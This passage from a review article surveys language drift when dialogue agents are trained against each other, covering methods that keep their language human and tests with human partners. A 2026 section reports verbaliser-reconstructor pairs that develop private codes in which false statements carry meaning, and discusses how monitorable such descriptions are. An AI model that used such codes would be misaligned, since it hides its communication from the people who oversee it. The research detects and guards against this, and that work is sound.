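| Q-Bot's memory | One state, updated every round | Attention to all earlier exchanges, with the caption encoded separately |
| Credit for an utterance | Reward for that round | Discounted return, which includes later rewards |
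| Mean reciprocal rank of human answers, supervised | 0.436 | 0.610 |
| The same after self-play | 0.428 | 0.459 |

Training length probably isn't the main explanation, because the schedules match. But the larger dataset gave the second pair more games per epoch, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the language breaks down if two agents learn from each other for too long.

The two studies' results conflict partly because they used different tests. Percentile rank can't reveal drift, because Q-Bot can guess well from strange English. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked people to rank dialogues for grammar, relevance and coherence. Both teams also measured how highly A-Bot ranked the human answer. Self-play barely changed this ranking in one study but lowered it sharply in the other, so the second pair of bots seems to have changed more, whatever the test. But even after self-play, the second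 A-Bot scored higher than the first, so this measure is a poor guide to the quality of the sentences an agent writes itself.

The remaining possible causes are the architecture and the method of assigning credit, which neither study varied on its own. Discounted returns add noise from later rounds, and noisier updates could degrade the pretrained English faster. A simpler cause may be a sign error. In Agarwal and colleagues' pseudocode, the reward has the opposite sign from their formula, so it is positive when the guess gets worse. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, especially as their other agents stayed coherent, but the same mistake in the program would have rewarded unhelpful exchanges.

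## Methods that keep the language human

Agents earn the same reward whether they use English or a consistent relabelling of it, so a method that prevents drift has to change some other part of the training loop. Researchers have kept training agents on human sentences, had them imitate a filtered version of their own output, given them several partners, and limited which parts of a network can learn from reward. Only two of the main studies involve questions and answers. The others use games with a single message, such as the translation game.

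### Mixing in human data

The most direct method is to keep training on human sentences during self-play. Each agent then minimises a combined loss:

L = L_reward + α · L_human

L_reward falls as the agents do better in the game, and L_human is the same cross-entropy loss as in supervised pretraining. The weight α sets how much the human sentences count.

In the earlier example, A-Bot says "red" for a red bus with probability p. If people in the recorded dialogues always say "red", the human loss is −ln p, which pushes p upwards at the rate α/p. If Q-Bot understands the word correctly only 40 percent of the time, the reward pushes p downwards at the rate 0.8. At p = 0.9, a weight of α = 1 gives an upward push of 1.11, which is enough to stop the drift. With α = 0.5 the upward push is only 0.56, and p falls until the two pushes are equal at 0.625. A-Bot then says "blue" for a red bus three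 times out of eight. A weight that is too low can therefore leave the agents with a mixture of English and private meanings.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried three values of α in the translation game. Their human sentences came from TED talks, while the game used photo captions. To check the meaning of each English message, they had a separate model use it to pick the right photograph out of 20, a task where guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

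| Training during the game | BLEU of German translations | BLEU of English messages | Right photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Receiver only | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Both agents, game loss only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Game loss, with a limit on message length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 18.9% |
| Game loss and human data, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Game loss and human data, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
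| Game loss and human data, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning (described below) | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the combined loss has an inherent trade-off between success and good English, but their results show this trade-off only at α = 5. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 added more than 10 points to the English score and barely lowered the German score. Raising it to 5 added about one more point in English and lowered the German score by 2.7 points.

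But the table shows each run at its highest German score, so it can hide problems that appear later in training. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that English scores under the combined loss suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 training steps. A higher α delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

Lu and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses to find out why the English collapsed. Early in training, the gradients were roughly perpendicular, so neither loss interfered much with the other. When the English collapsed, the gradients began to point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect the difference between TED talks and captions is the cause. The game would strongly reinforce a word that is common in captions but rare in talks, while the human data would give it little support.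 The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, human sentences from the task itself would work better, but they are the most expensive to collect.

### Seeded iterated learning

Iterated learning comes from Simon Kirby's research on how languages evolve. In Kirby's models, each generation learns the language from a limited number of examples produced by the one before. Regular patterns survive because a learner can work them out from a few examples, while many irregular ones disappear. Cogswell and colleagues used a similar effect when they replaced agents to make an invented language more compositional. Lu and colleagues use it to preserve a language that the agents already have:

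1. Pretrain a sender and a receiver on human data. They are the first students.
2. Copy the students to make a teacher sender and a teacher receiver.
3. Let the teachers play the game and learn from its reward for k₁ steps.
4. Have the teacher sender write its most probable message for each input, and train the student sender to reproduce these messages for k₂ steps.
5. Freeze the student sender, and train the student receiver on the game for k₂′ steps so that it learns to understand the new messages.
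6. Go back to step 2 with the updated students.

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues set k₁ to 4,000, k₂ to 200 and k₂′ to 300. The student sender learns only what it can pick up by briefly imitating the teacher, never directly from reward.

Suppose that during the game the teacher's probability of writing "child" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and its probability of writing "punk" rises to 0.4. The teacher's most probable word is still "child", so the student sees only "child" and the drift goes no further. If "punk" overtakes "child", the student learns the new meaning. The teacher therefore has to play long enough to learn something useful, but not so long that this happens. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues got the best results with intermediate values of k₁.

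They attribute the filtering mainly to the short imitation period, which keeps the student from memorising the teacher's oddities. Yet in that smaller experiment, very long imitation did harm only when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities, which in the example would include the 0.4 for "punk", and not when it copied the teacher's most probable messages. Using only the most probable message therefore seems to do much of the filtering.

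The smaller experiment used an object game like that of Lowe and colleagues, but with five properties, five values for each property and an intended language of 25 words. Lu and colleagues pretrained the agents on only 10 of the 3,125 objects, because with more examples the agents solved the game in the intended language and there was no drift to study. They used another 30 objects for self-play and the rest for testing.

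After pretraining, the sender chose about 65 percent of its words correctly. Even training on the game loss alone raised this figure on new objects, as one would expect if reward strengthens whichever meaning is already most likely. But the receiver's success rose more than the sender's accuracy, so the receiver must have learned to understand some of the wrong words. The same happened with the combined loss. Seeded iterated learning scored highest on both success and word accuracy.

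In the translation game, this method produced the best German and left the English score at its starting level. It beat the combined loss with α = 1 by only 0.9 points in German and did slightly worse on both English measures in the table. Its messages scored as more fluent than the pretrained agent's under a language model, but they were no better for finding the right photograph. The method improved the form of the messages more than their meaning. For a caption about a woman and "her violin", both this method and the combined loss produced "a woman playing a piece on his violin", whereas the pretrained agent got the pronoun right.

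Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare translations in pairs. When people could see the French sentence, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the pretrained agent in 60 percent of comparisons and to the combined loss in 63 percent. When they couldn't see it, they preferred the pretrained agent to seeded iterated learning in 59 percent. These differences could be due to chance. People clearly preferred both methods to the game loss alone, and clearly preferred human captions to both methods.

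The protection lasts only while the method is running. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and continued with ordinary self-play, the English score immediately fell sharply, while the German score kept improving. When every new student started from the original pretrained model, the agents' success soon stopped improving.

Because the students never return to human sentences, they also get worse at predicting what people write. The later version therefore trains the teacher on the combined loss, L_reward + α · L_human, while the student still only imitates the teacher. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, this version avoided the late collapse, matched the other methods in German and finished with the highest English score. It predicted human translations better than the original version did, though not as well as the combined loss alone. They also tried adding the human sentences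 to the student's imitation data, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on the proportions of the mix. Training for 200,000 steps took 17 hours with the game loss alone, 18 with seeded iterated learning, and 24 with either method that uses human data.

### Changing partners

Agarwal and colleagues argue that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to a whole community, and a private language for each acquaintance would be impractical. They therefore trained one Q-Bot with three A-Bots, or three Q-Bots with one A-Bot. Bots in the same role started with the same pretrained weights. For each batch of photographs, one of the three, chosen at random, played with the single bot in the other role, and only those two learned from the rewards.

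The "red" and "blue" example shows why this should help. If Q-Bot's only partner has completely swapped the two words, the reward pushes Q-Bot towards the swapped meanings at a rate of 4. If only one of three A-Bots has swapped them and the other two use the English meanings with probability 0.9, the average probability of English use is 0.6, and the reward pushes Q-Bot towards English at a rate of 8 × 0.6 − 4 = 0.8. The odd A-Bot then loses reward until it changes back. But if two of the three have swapped the words, the average is 0.3 and the reward pushes Q-Bot towards the swapped meanings. A community therefore discourages private meanings within a single pair, but it can still drift as a group, especially when its members start as identical copies with the same poorly learned words.

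The table shows how highly A-Bot ranked the human answer among 100 candidates.

| Training | Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | Mean rank (lower is better) | Human answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.610 | 5.32 | 72.7% |
| One Q-Bot, one A-Bot | 0.459 | 7.10 | 72.3% |
| One Q-Bot, three A-Bots | 0.601 | 5.50 | 72.5% |
| Three Q-Bots, one A-Bot | 0.590 | 5.56 | 72.6% |

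Using three bots in either role restored nearly all of the reciprocal rank that the single pair had lost. These scores can be compared only with each other, because Agarwal and colleagues probably calculated the mean rank differently from other teams. Earlier models by other teams put the human answer in the top ten almost as often but had mean ranks of about 14.

They also asked 61 people to rank the four systems' dialogues about 102 photographs from best (1) to worst (4). These are the average ranks:

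| | Supervised only | One Q-Bot, one A-Bot | One Q-Bot, three A-Bots | Three Q-Bots, one A-Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Coherence, judged as the questioner | 2.08 | 3.73 | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| Coherence, judged as the answerer | 2.09 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 1.90 |

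The single pair was significantly worse than every other system on every measure. The other three were mostly too close to tell apart, so the communities restored the dialogue to the level of the supervised bots but did not clearly improve on it. The communities also kept the main benefit of self-play, since their guesses, unlike the supervised pair's, did not get worse from round to round.

Each of the three bots in a role plays only about a third of the games, so it trains less. But less training alone does not seem to explain why the communities drifted less, because the bot without copies plays in every game and kept its English too. The single Q-Bot with three partners had an average rank of 2.20 for relevance, against 3.57 for the Q-Bot in the single pair.

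A stronger objection is that the comparison depends on one unusually bad pair. Das and colleagues' single pair drifted much less, so a community might have had little drift to correct. The rankings are also relative. Because people ranked a nearly incoherent system last, an average rank of about 2 shows only that the other three are better than that system. The method is easy to try because it needs no extra games or human data, only memory for the additional networks.

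### Letting reward choose among sentences

In all of these methods, reward still changes the network that writes the sentences, though in seeded iterated learning it does so through the teacher. Lazaridou and colleagues prevent this by using separate networks for how to say something and what to say. In their game with two cartoon scenes, they train a captioning model on human descriptions, then freeze it. This model sees only the target scene and proposes 20 sentences. A second, smaller network, the reranker, sees both scenes and learns by REINFORCE which sentence to send, so reward affects only the choice among the proposed sentences.

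Their most successful reranker, the "noisy channel", scores each sentence s by multiplying two probabilities:

score(s) = p(target | s, both scenes) × p(s | target scene)

One reranker scores each sentence by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the right scene after hearing the sentence. The second is the probability the captioning model gives the sentence. Suppose the captioning model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.5 and "Jenny is by the fire" 0.4. If Mike has a hat in both scenes, the first sentence gives the listener an even chance and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only the target scene has a fire, the speaker might estimate the listener's chance at 0.9 for the second sentence, which would then score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the speaker should prefer it. The other reranker, a product of experts, learns a score for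 each sentence directly and may or may not multiply it by the caption's probability.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested each speaker with the listener it had trained with and then with people. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented language, reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
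| Reward changes the captioning model | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Reward and human captions, human weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Reward and human captions, human weight 1 | 90% | 69% |
| Product of experts, without the caption's probability | 92% | 81% |
| Product of experts, with the caption's probability | 91% | 78% |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 86% |

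Every speaker whose captioning model was trained with reward did worse with people than the plain captioning model, which was trained without it. This includes the speakers trained with the combined loss, which had done very well in the translation game. Their success with their own listeners did not reveal the problem. Only the noisy channel did significantly better with people than the plain captioning model. When a human speaker chose the most distinctive caption, people understood it 97 percent of the time, so there was still room for improvement.

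Freezing the captioning model does not guarantee true sentences. The model sometimes generates false ones, and the reranker can learn to choose them if the listener responds well to them. The earlier example of "tree" for the ground came from a product-of-experts speaker.

The agents developed private understandings even when their English was perfect. In a further test, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the 20 proposals with captions that people had written for the target scene. When only the reranker learned from reward, the speaker succeeded 88 percent of the time with its own listener and 92 percent with people. When both agents' image-recognition networks also learned, success rose to 96 percent with the listener but fell to 88 percent with people. Since people had written the captions, this was pragmatic drift alone.

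A fixed listener should prevent this kind of joint adjustment, but it improved only some speakers' success with people. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on distinctive human captions, froze it and used it to reward new speakers. Success with people rose from 81 to 86 percent for the product of experts and from 69 to 75 percent for the captioning model with the penalty. It barely changed for the noisy channel and fell from 71 to 68 percent for the combined loss.

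The main limit of reranking is that the speaker can only say what the captioning model proposes. That matters little for cartoon scenes, where 20 captions usually include a useful one. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with more general language models, whose sentences may not fit the situation at all.

### Letting reward choose what to ask

*Dialog without Dialog Data* applied a similar separation to questions. Its Q-Bot asks questions to pick a photograph from a small set. It learns to ask them from a dataset of single questions about photographs, without any recorded dialogues. Each question comes with at least two similar photographs that have different answers, such as two birds with different things in their beaks, so every question is an example of how to tell two pictures apart. A-Bot is a frozen question-answering model that can reply that a question is not relevant.

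Q-Bot has a planner, which decides what to ask about, and a speaker, which puts the question into words. The planner passes the speaker a code z of 128 variables, each with four possible values. In the first stage of training, the speaker learns to reconstruct human questions from such codes. This stage maximises

E[log p(question | z)] − (1/128) · Σₙ D(zₙ ‖ uniform)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one variable's distribution and a uniform distribution over its four values. D is zero if the four values are equally likely and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if the question completely determines the value. The penalty discourages encoding details that the speaker doesn't need.

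The team then freezes the speaker and trains the rest of Q-Bot on the game alone. For the first 20 epochs, Q-Bot learns to keep track of a dialogue while its question planning stays fixed. The planning can also change during the next five epochs.

The table compares this Q-Bot with one that never trained on the game and with an unrestricted version that has a continuous code, no penalty and a speaker that keeps learning.

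| Game | No game training | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 similar everyday photographs, 1 question | 73% | 71% | 82% |
| 2 random everyday photographs, 5 questions | 64% | 86% | 95% |
| 9 everyday photographs, 9 questions | 18% | 78% | 53% |
| 9 animal photographs, 9 questions | 47% | 48% | 74% |
| 9 bird photographs, 9 questions | 36% | 38% | 74% |
| 4 photographs, 4 questions, a person answering | 23% | 45% | 69% |

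The restricted Q-Bot was far more successful with people than the other two were. People found its questions easier to understand than the unrestricted version's in 49 percent of comparisons and harder in 18 percent, with the rest tied. As in negotiation, freezing the partner was not enough to keep the language human. The unrestricted version drifted into near-gibberish even though its partner had learned from human questions.

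The restriction can reduce accuracy. On the nine everyday photographs, the unrestricted Q-Bot guessed correctly 25 percentage points more often than the restricted one, but it used language that people would struggle to follow.

The team also removed parts of the design one at a time. Unfreezing the speaker made little difference to the automatic scores, although the questions became somewhat harder to understand. The penalty mattered more than the discrete code, unsurprisingly, since 128 variables with four values each allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations. When the team kept the questions from improving during the game, average accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 81 percent for the full method and 72 percent before any game training. Most of the gain therefore came from using the answers better. Q-Bot's questions stayed human partly because reward changed them so little, and the method has not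 yet been shown to teach an agent to ask much better ones.

Newer proposals also limit what training can change. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) suggests freezing some layers of a language model or using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), both models stay frozen and only their prompts change.

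### What each method protects

The evidence on the three kinds of drift is uneven. Drift in grammar is the easiest to measure, while a pair's private understandings can be detected only with a new listener.

| Method | Grammar (structural drift) | Meaning (semantic drift) | Private understandings (pragmatic drift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data in the loss | Good at a suitable α, but can collapse late | Good if the human data covers the game's vocabulary | Weak: 94% success with its own listener, 71% with people |
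| Seeded iterated learning | Better than before self-play | About the same as before | Not tested with human listeners |
| Changing partners | About as good as supervised bots | Relevance about as good as supervised bots | Should discourage those of a single pair, but not of the whole group |
| Choosing among sentences | Mostly good | Can select false sentences | Good for the noisy channel, weaker if more of the network learns |
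| Choosing what to ask | Good | Questions stay relevant to the photographs | 69% success with people, against 45% without the restrictions |

The methods can complement each other. Human data ties words to their usual meanings, much as the visual-grounding reward does in the translation game. A new or fixed listener makes it harder for the agents to rely on meanings that only they share. None of these studies combined human data, several partners and a frozen speaker in one system.

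### Tests from 2026

Several recent tests concern natural language autoencoders, which resemble the image-guessing game without the questions. One model, the verbaliser, takes a vector of a language model's internal activations and describes it in English. A second, the reconstructor, estimates the vector from the description alone. Both are trained to make the estimate accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this goal doesn't require readable text. Supervised pretraining, and a penalty for moving away from the style it produced, keep the descriptions in fluent English.

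In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained such pairs, each a verbaliser and a reconstructor, on artificial data whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed a private code in which false statements helped the reconstructor. Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had not trained with the verbaliser. Changing a coded statement affected the reconstruction in 53 to 89 percent of cases with the original partner, but in only 8 to 23 percent with the new one. True statements kept their effect with the new partner. The same swap would be an easy way to test Q-Bot and A-Bot for a private code.

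Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, generalizes the "red" and "blue" argument by proving that a consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. Denamganaï also tested two publicly released pairs and found signs of private conventions in one and none in the other. But even the second pair's descriptions were a poor guide to details. When another language model used them to pick out a true account of a conversation from similar false ones, it closed only 12 percent of the gap between its score without relevant evidence and a perfect score. It closed more than 90 percent when it read the conversation itself.

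Another method is to reward true statements directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to check the descriptions, rewarding claims that were verifiably true and penalising those that were verifiably false. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, much like the "I can't tell" answers of the supervised A-Bot. They then added it only for a final 50 steps, after 500 ordinary ones, which improved accuracy substantially with little loss on most other tests.

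Researchers still dispute whether keeping a model's language human must lower its performance. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for the right answer. They define drift as the divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The proof depends on the best policy assigning all its probability to the most likely answer, while human language always assigns some to others. A model can therefore drift in this sense just by becoming more certain of its answer, without changing a word of its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but still count it as drift. The theorem doesn't show that readable wording itself lowers the reward.

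Experiments differ on whether keeping the language human reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for which a penalty on mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance. The unrestricted Q-Bot's advantage with nine everyday photographs also suggests that restrictions reduce performance. In the translation game, however, seeded iterated learning produced better German than unrestricted self-play, and human data with α = 1 did no harm.

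## Tests with human partners

Researchers use the term "human study" for three different tests of these agents. In the first, people read a dialogue between two bots and guess the image. In the second, they rate a dialogue for qualities such as fluency. In the third, they take one bot's place and play the game with the other bot. Only the third test involves a human partner, and bots that do well in the first two can still fail it.

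### Reading a dialogue and guessing

Das and colleagues showed people a ten-round dialogue between Q-Bot and A-Bot and a set of 16 images, and asked for their top five guesses as to which image the bots were discussing. The true image's mean rank was 3.70 with dialogues from the supervised pair and 2.73 with dialogues from the self-play pair. The mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.518 to 0.622.

This result is good evidence that the self-play dialogues contain more information that a person can use. Das and colleagues also conclude that the bots' language has stayed English, but the test is a weak check on that, because a reader can skip whatever makes no sense and use the rest. The test is also weak evidence about how well A-Bot would answer a person's questions. The self-play Q-Bot had shifted towards questions that A-Bot was better at answering, and a person doesn't know which ones those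 are.

*Enhancing Visual Dialog Questioner with Entity-based Strategy Learning and Augmented Guesser* (2021) used the same test with sets of 16 images, each containing the true image, its five nearest neighbours as hard alternatives and ten random images as easy ones. Six postgraduate students guessed more successfully from the new questioner's dialogues than from those of earlier self-play questioners, but they did best with dialogues between people.

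### Rating a dialogue

Ratings can miss whether a bot is any use as a partner. In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, crowd workers compared questions from different versions of Q-Bot. They judged how understandable the questions were without seeing the images, and how relevant they were with the images in view. The version that had trained on the game with a frozen speaker did about as well as the version that had never trained on the game:

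| | With game training | Without game training |
|---|---|---|
| Judged more understandable | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| Judged more relevant | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Right photograph out of four, with a person answering | 69% | 23% |

(The remaining judgements were ties.)

With a person answering, the version without game training guessed no better than chance. Its questions were fine, but it couldn't use the answers. The workers rated only games in which every version had guessed correctly with the automatic A-Bot, so the ratings may also overstate how good the weaker versions are. Murahari and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues likewise got their favourable ratings from people judging dialogues between bots.

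### People question A-Bot

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) put people in Q-Bot's place. The player saw a pool of images and a computer-written caption of the secret one, and made a first guess. In each of nine rounds, the player typed a question, read A-Bot's answer and picked the most likely image. After the last round, the player clicked on images until they found the secret one, and the number of clicks was its rank.

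For each version of A-Bot, 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed ten games, for a total of 560. Each worker earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $3 for good guesses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each worker to ten games because people get better at predicting a bot's answers as they get used to it.

The mean rank of the secret image (lower is better) was 6.86 with the supervised A-Bot and 7.19 with the self-play one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.44), and both teams did about 25 percent better than random guessing. In the results table, the supervised A-Bot also has the higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.27 against 0.25, although according to the text the self-play A-Bot did better on this measure. The published conference version contains the same contradiction. Either way, the difference is within the margin of error.

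The players also rated A-Bot on six qualities, including accuracy, detail and fluency, and again there was no significant difference. Das and colleagues had described the self-play answers as much more detailed, but the players did not rate them significantly higher on detail.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress between bots does not seem to predict progress with people. Their comparison with pairs of bots suggests a simpler explanation. The table gives the mean rank of the secret image for each combination:

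| Questioner | Supervised A-Bot | Self-play A-Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised Q-Bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Self-play Q-Bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Replacing the supervised Q-Bot with the self-play one improves the mean rank from 5.6 to 4.7 when A-Bot is supervised. Replacing the supervised A-Bot with the self-play one improves it from 5.6 to 5.3 when Q-Bot is supervised, and not at all when Q-Bot is the self-play version. Nearly all of the gain from self-play therefore came from the questioner, which is the role the people took over. The study would probably have missed A-Bot's small improvement even if it had carried over fully to people, because each human average has a margin of error of more than 0.5. The study is decent evidence that self-play did not make A-Bot much more useful to people, but it can't show whether Q-Bot's gain holds with a human partner.

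Every pair of bots did better than the human teams, but the image pools may have favoured Q-Bot. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built the pools using features from VGG-19, a network closely related to VGG-16, whose features Q-Bot predicts. For each of 80 kinds of object, they averaged the feature vectors of all photographs containing it and took the photograph nearest the average as a possible secret image. They then added distractors at increasing distances from that image and chose ten pools of medium difficulty by eye.

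The secret image was thus at the centre of its pool and close to the average for its kind of object. A network trained on squared error tends to guess an average when it is unsure, so even a vague guess, such as the features of a typical bus picture, could be close to the secret image. People did not have this advantage. However, the two networks' features differ, and nobody has measured how large the advantage was.

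### People answer Q-Bot

Chattopadhyay and colleagues left the opposite test, in which people answer Q-Bot's questions, to future work. Zhou, Arnold and Yu (2019) ran this test with six college students in *Building Task-Oriented Visual Dialog Systems Through Alternative Optimization*. The questioner had a caption, asked five questions and picked one of 20 images, so random guessing would be correct in 5 percent of games.

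They compared the self-play Q-Bot of Das and colleagues with a new questioner, which picks a likely image after every round and considers it when asking the next question. Reward trains the new questioner's choice of image and the encoder that summarises the dialogue, but not the decoder that writes the questions. Every other epoch, the questioner instead gets supervised training on human dialogues, to keep the encoder and decoder close to human language.

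| | Self-play Q-Bot | New questioner, supervised only | New questioner, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won, caption from the dataset | 59.6% | 62.7% | 67.5% |
| Games won, caption written by the player | 29.2% | 40.6% | 67.6% |
| Fluency rating, dataset captions | 4.19 | 4.18 | 4.40 |
| Relevance rating, dataset captions | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.02 |

Reward made no significant difference to the new questioner's success with captions from the dataset, but it helped a lot when players wrote their own captions. The students played fewer games with their own captions, so the percentages for those games are less certain. Still, this is the best evidence that a questioner's gain from reward can carry over to human partners.

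Zhou and colleagues did not test the supervised version of Q-Bot with people, so they can't show whether self-play made it a better or worse partner. Self-play did make Q-Bot worse at predicting the questions in human dialogues. Its perplexity rose from 79 to 545, an almost sevenfold increase that they call marginal. The students still found the self-play Q-Bot about as fluent as the supervised version of the new questioner.

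The self-play Q-Bot's weakness was that it asked irrelevant and repetitive questions. In a game about bunches of bananas for sale, it asked whether the scene was in a zoo, and asked three times whether there were any people. When other evaluators saw dialogues from all three questioners side by side, they picked the self-play Q-Bot's as the most relevant in only 9 percent of cases.

*Dialog without Dialog Data* also had people answer a questioner's questions, and contrasts its success with the result of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues had people ask the questions.

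*Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples* (2021) measured how much the questions contribute. In one experiment, a person described one of 25 photographs and then answered the model's questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A". The questions improved the model's choice of photograph by 16.5 percent over the description alone. Few other studies with human partners report this comparison, although the caption can account for most of a good score in the image-guessing game.

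### Why agents fail with unfamiliar partners

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go without training against people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success need not extend to cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes. In one of their examples, the agent would score 3 points against a perfect opponent but scores 7 because the person chooses badly. In a cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner may choose a plan that would score 8 points with that partner but scores 1 when the person does something else.

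They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of other agents, and agents that started with self-play and then practised with a model of human play. For each kitchen, they split about 16 recorded human games into two sets. They trained the model of human play to imitate one set, and trained a second model on the other set to stand in for a person during testing.

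Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents that had practised with the human model earned significantly more reward than either of the other types. The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for the person to deliver the soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

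Training with the human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn an agent's habits and work around them, for example by keeping out of its usual path. A good score in any test with human partners may therefore be due to the person's flexibility. A-Bot's players may have adapted similarly. Most of their questions could be answered with yes or no, and some players typed only "people" or "any cars", which did not seem to change A-Bot's performance.

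Hu and colleagues studied zero-shot coordination, in which agents have to work with a new partner without practising together. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they match on any of the first nine and 0.9 if they match on the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine because those score higher. But separate training runs settle on different levers, and two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, so they score 0.11 on average. They would do much better with the tenth lever, which both can identify because it is the only one with a different score.

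Their method, other-play, trains an agent to maximise

E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, J is the expected reward, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agreement to use the third lever then fails most of the time, so the agents learn to choose the tenth.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colours and numbers. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners, but only 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffled the colours during training and raised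 the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding the task of predicting whether a card was playable raised it to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The same self-play bot had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with bots that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. A bot can therefore play well with separately trained bots that used the same method and still play poorly with people.

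Other-play would not solve the problem of private vocabularies in the image-guessing game. If training shuffled the meanings of all of A-Bot's words at random, Q-Bot could learn almost nothing from a single answer. The rules make every word equally suitable for every meaning, so no word stands out as the tenth lever does. The agents need something from outside the game, such as human dialogues, to settle on English.

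### Recent work on unfamiliar partners

Most recent tests with people use *Overcooked*, where the players exchange no words. They are evidence about shared habits, and only indirectly about language.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the task. They first trained a group of agents by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens, and kept early, middle and late versions of each agent so that the group included beginners as well as skilled players. They then froze the group and trained a new agent to work with all of its members. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

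In two kitchens, 73 people played with the new agent and five others. They scored significantly higher with the new agent and rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, even though it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. In a simpler foraging game, agents still formed private habits even after self-play in many settings, and they did about half as well as the new agent with new partners in new settings.

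This suggests that the communities of bots that Agarwal and colleagues trained might work better if the bots had different training histories and levels of skill. The bots in each role all started from the same weights, so they varied less than such a group would.

An agent can also try to work out its partner's strategy during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 people and found that an agent of this kind achieved higher team scores than two alternatives. People trusted it significantly more than one of the alternatives, but not significantly more than the other. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which includes a study with 40 people, also counts how often players block each other per delivery, which helps detect agents that score well while constantly getting in a person's way.

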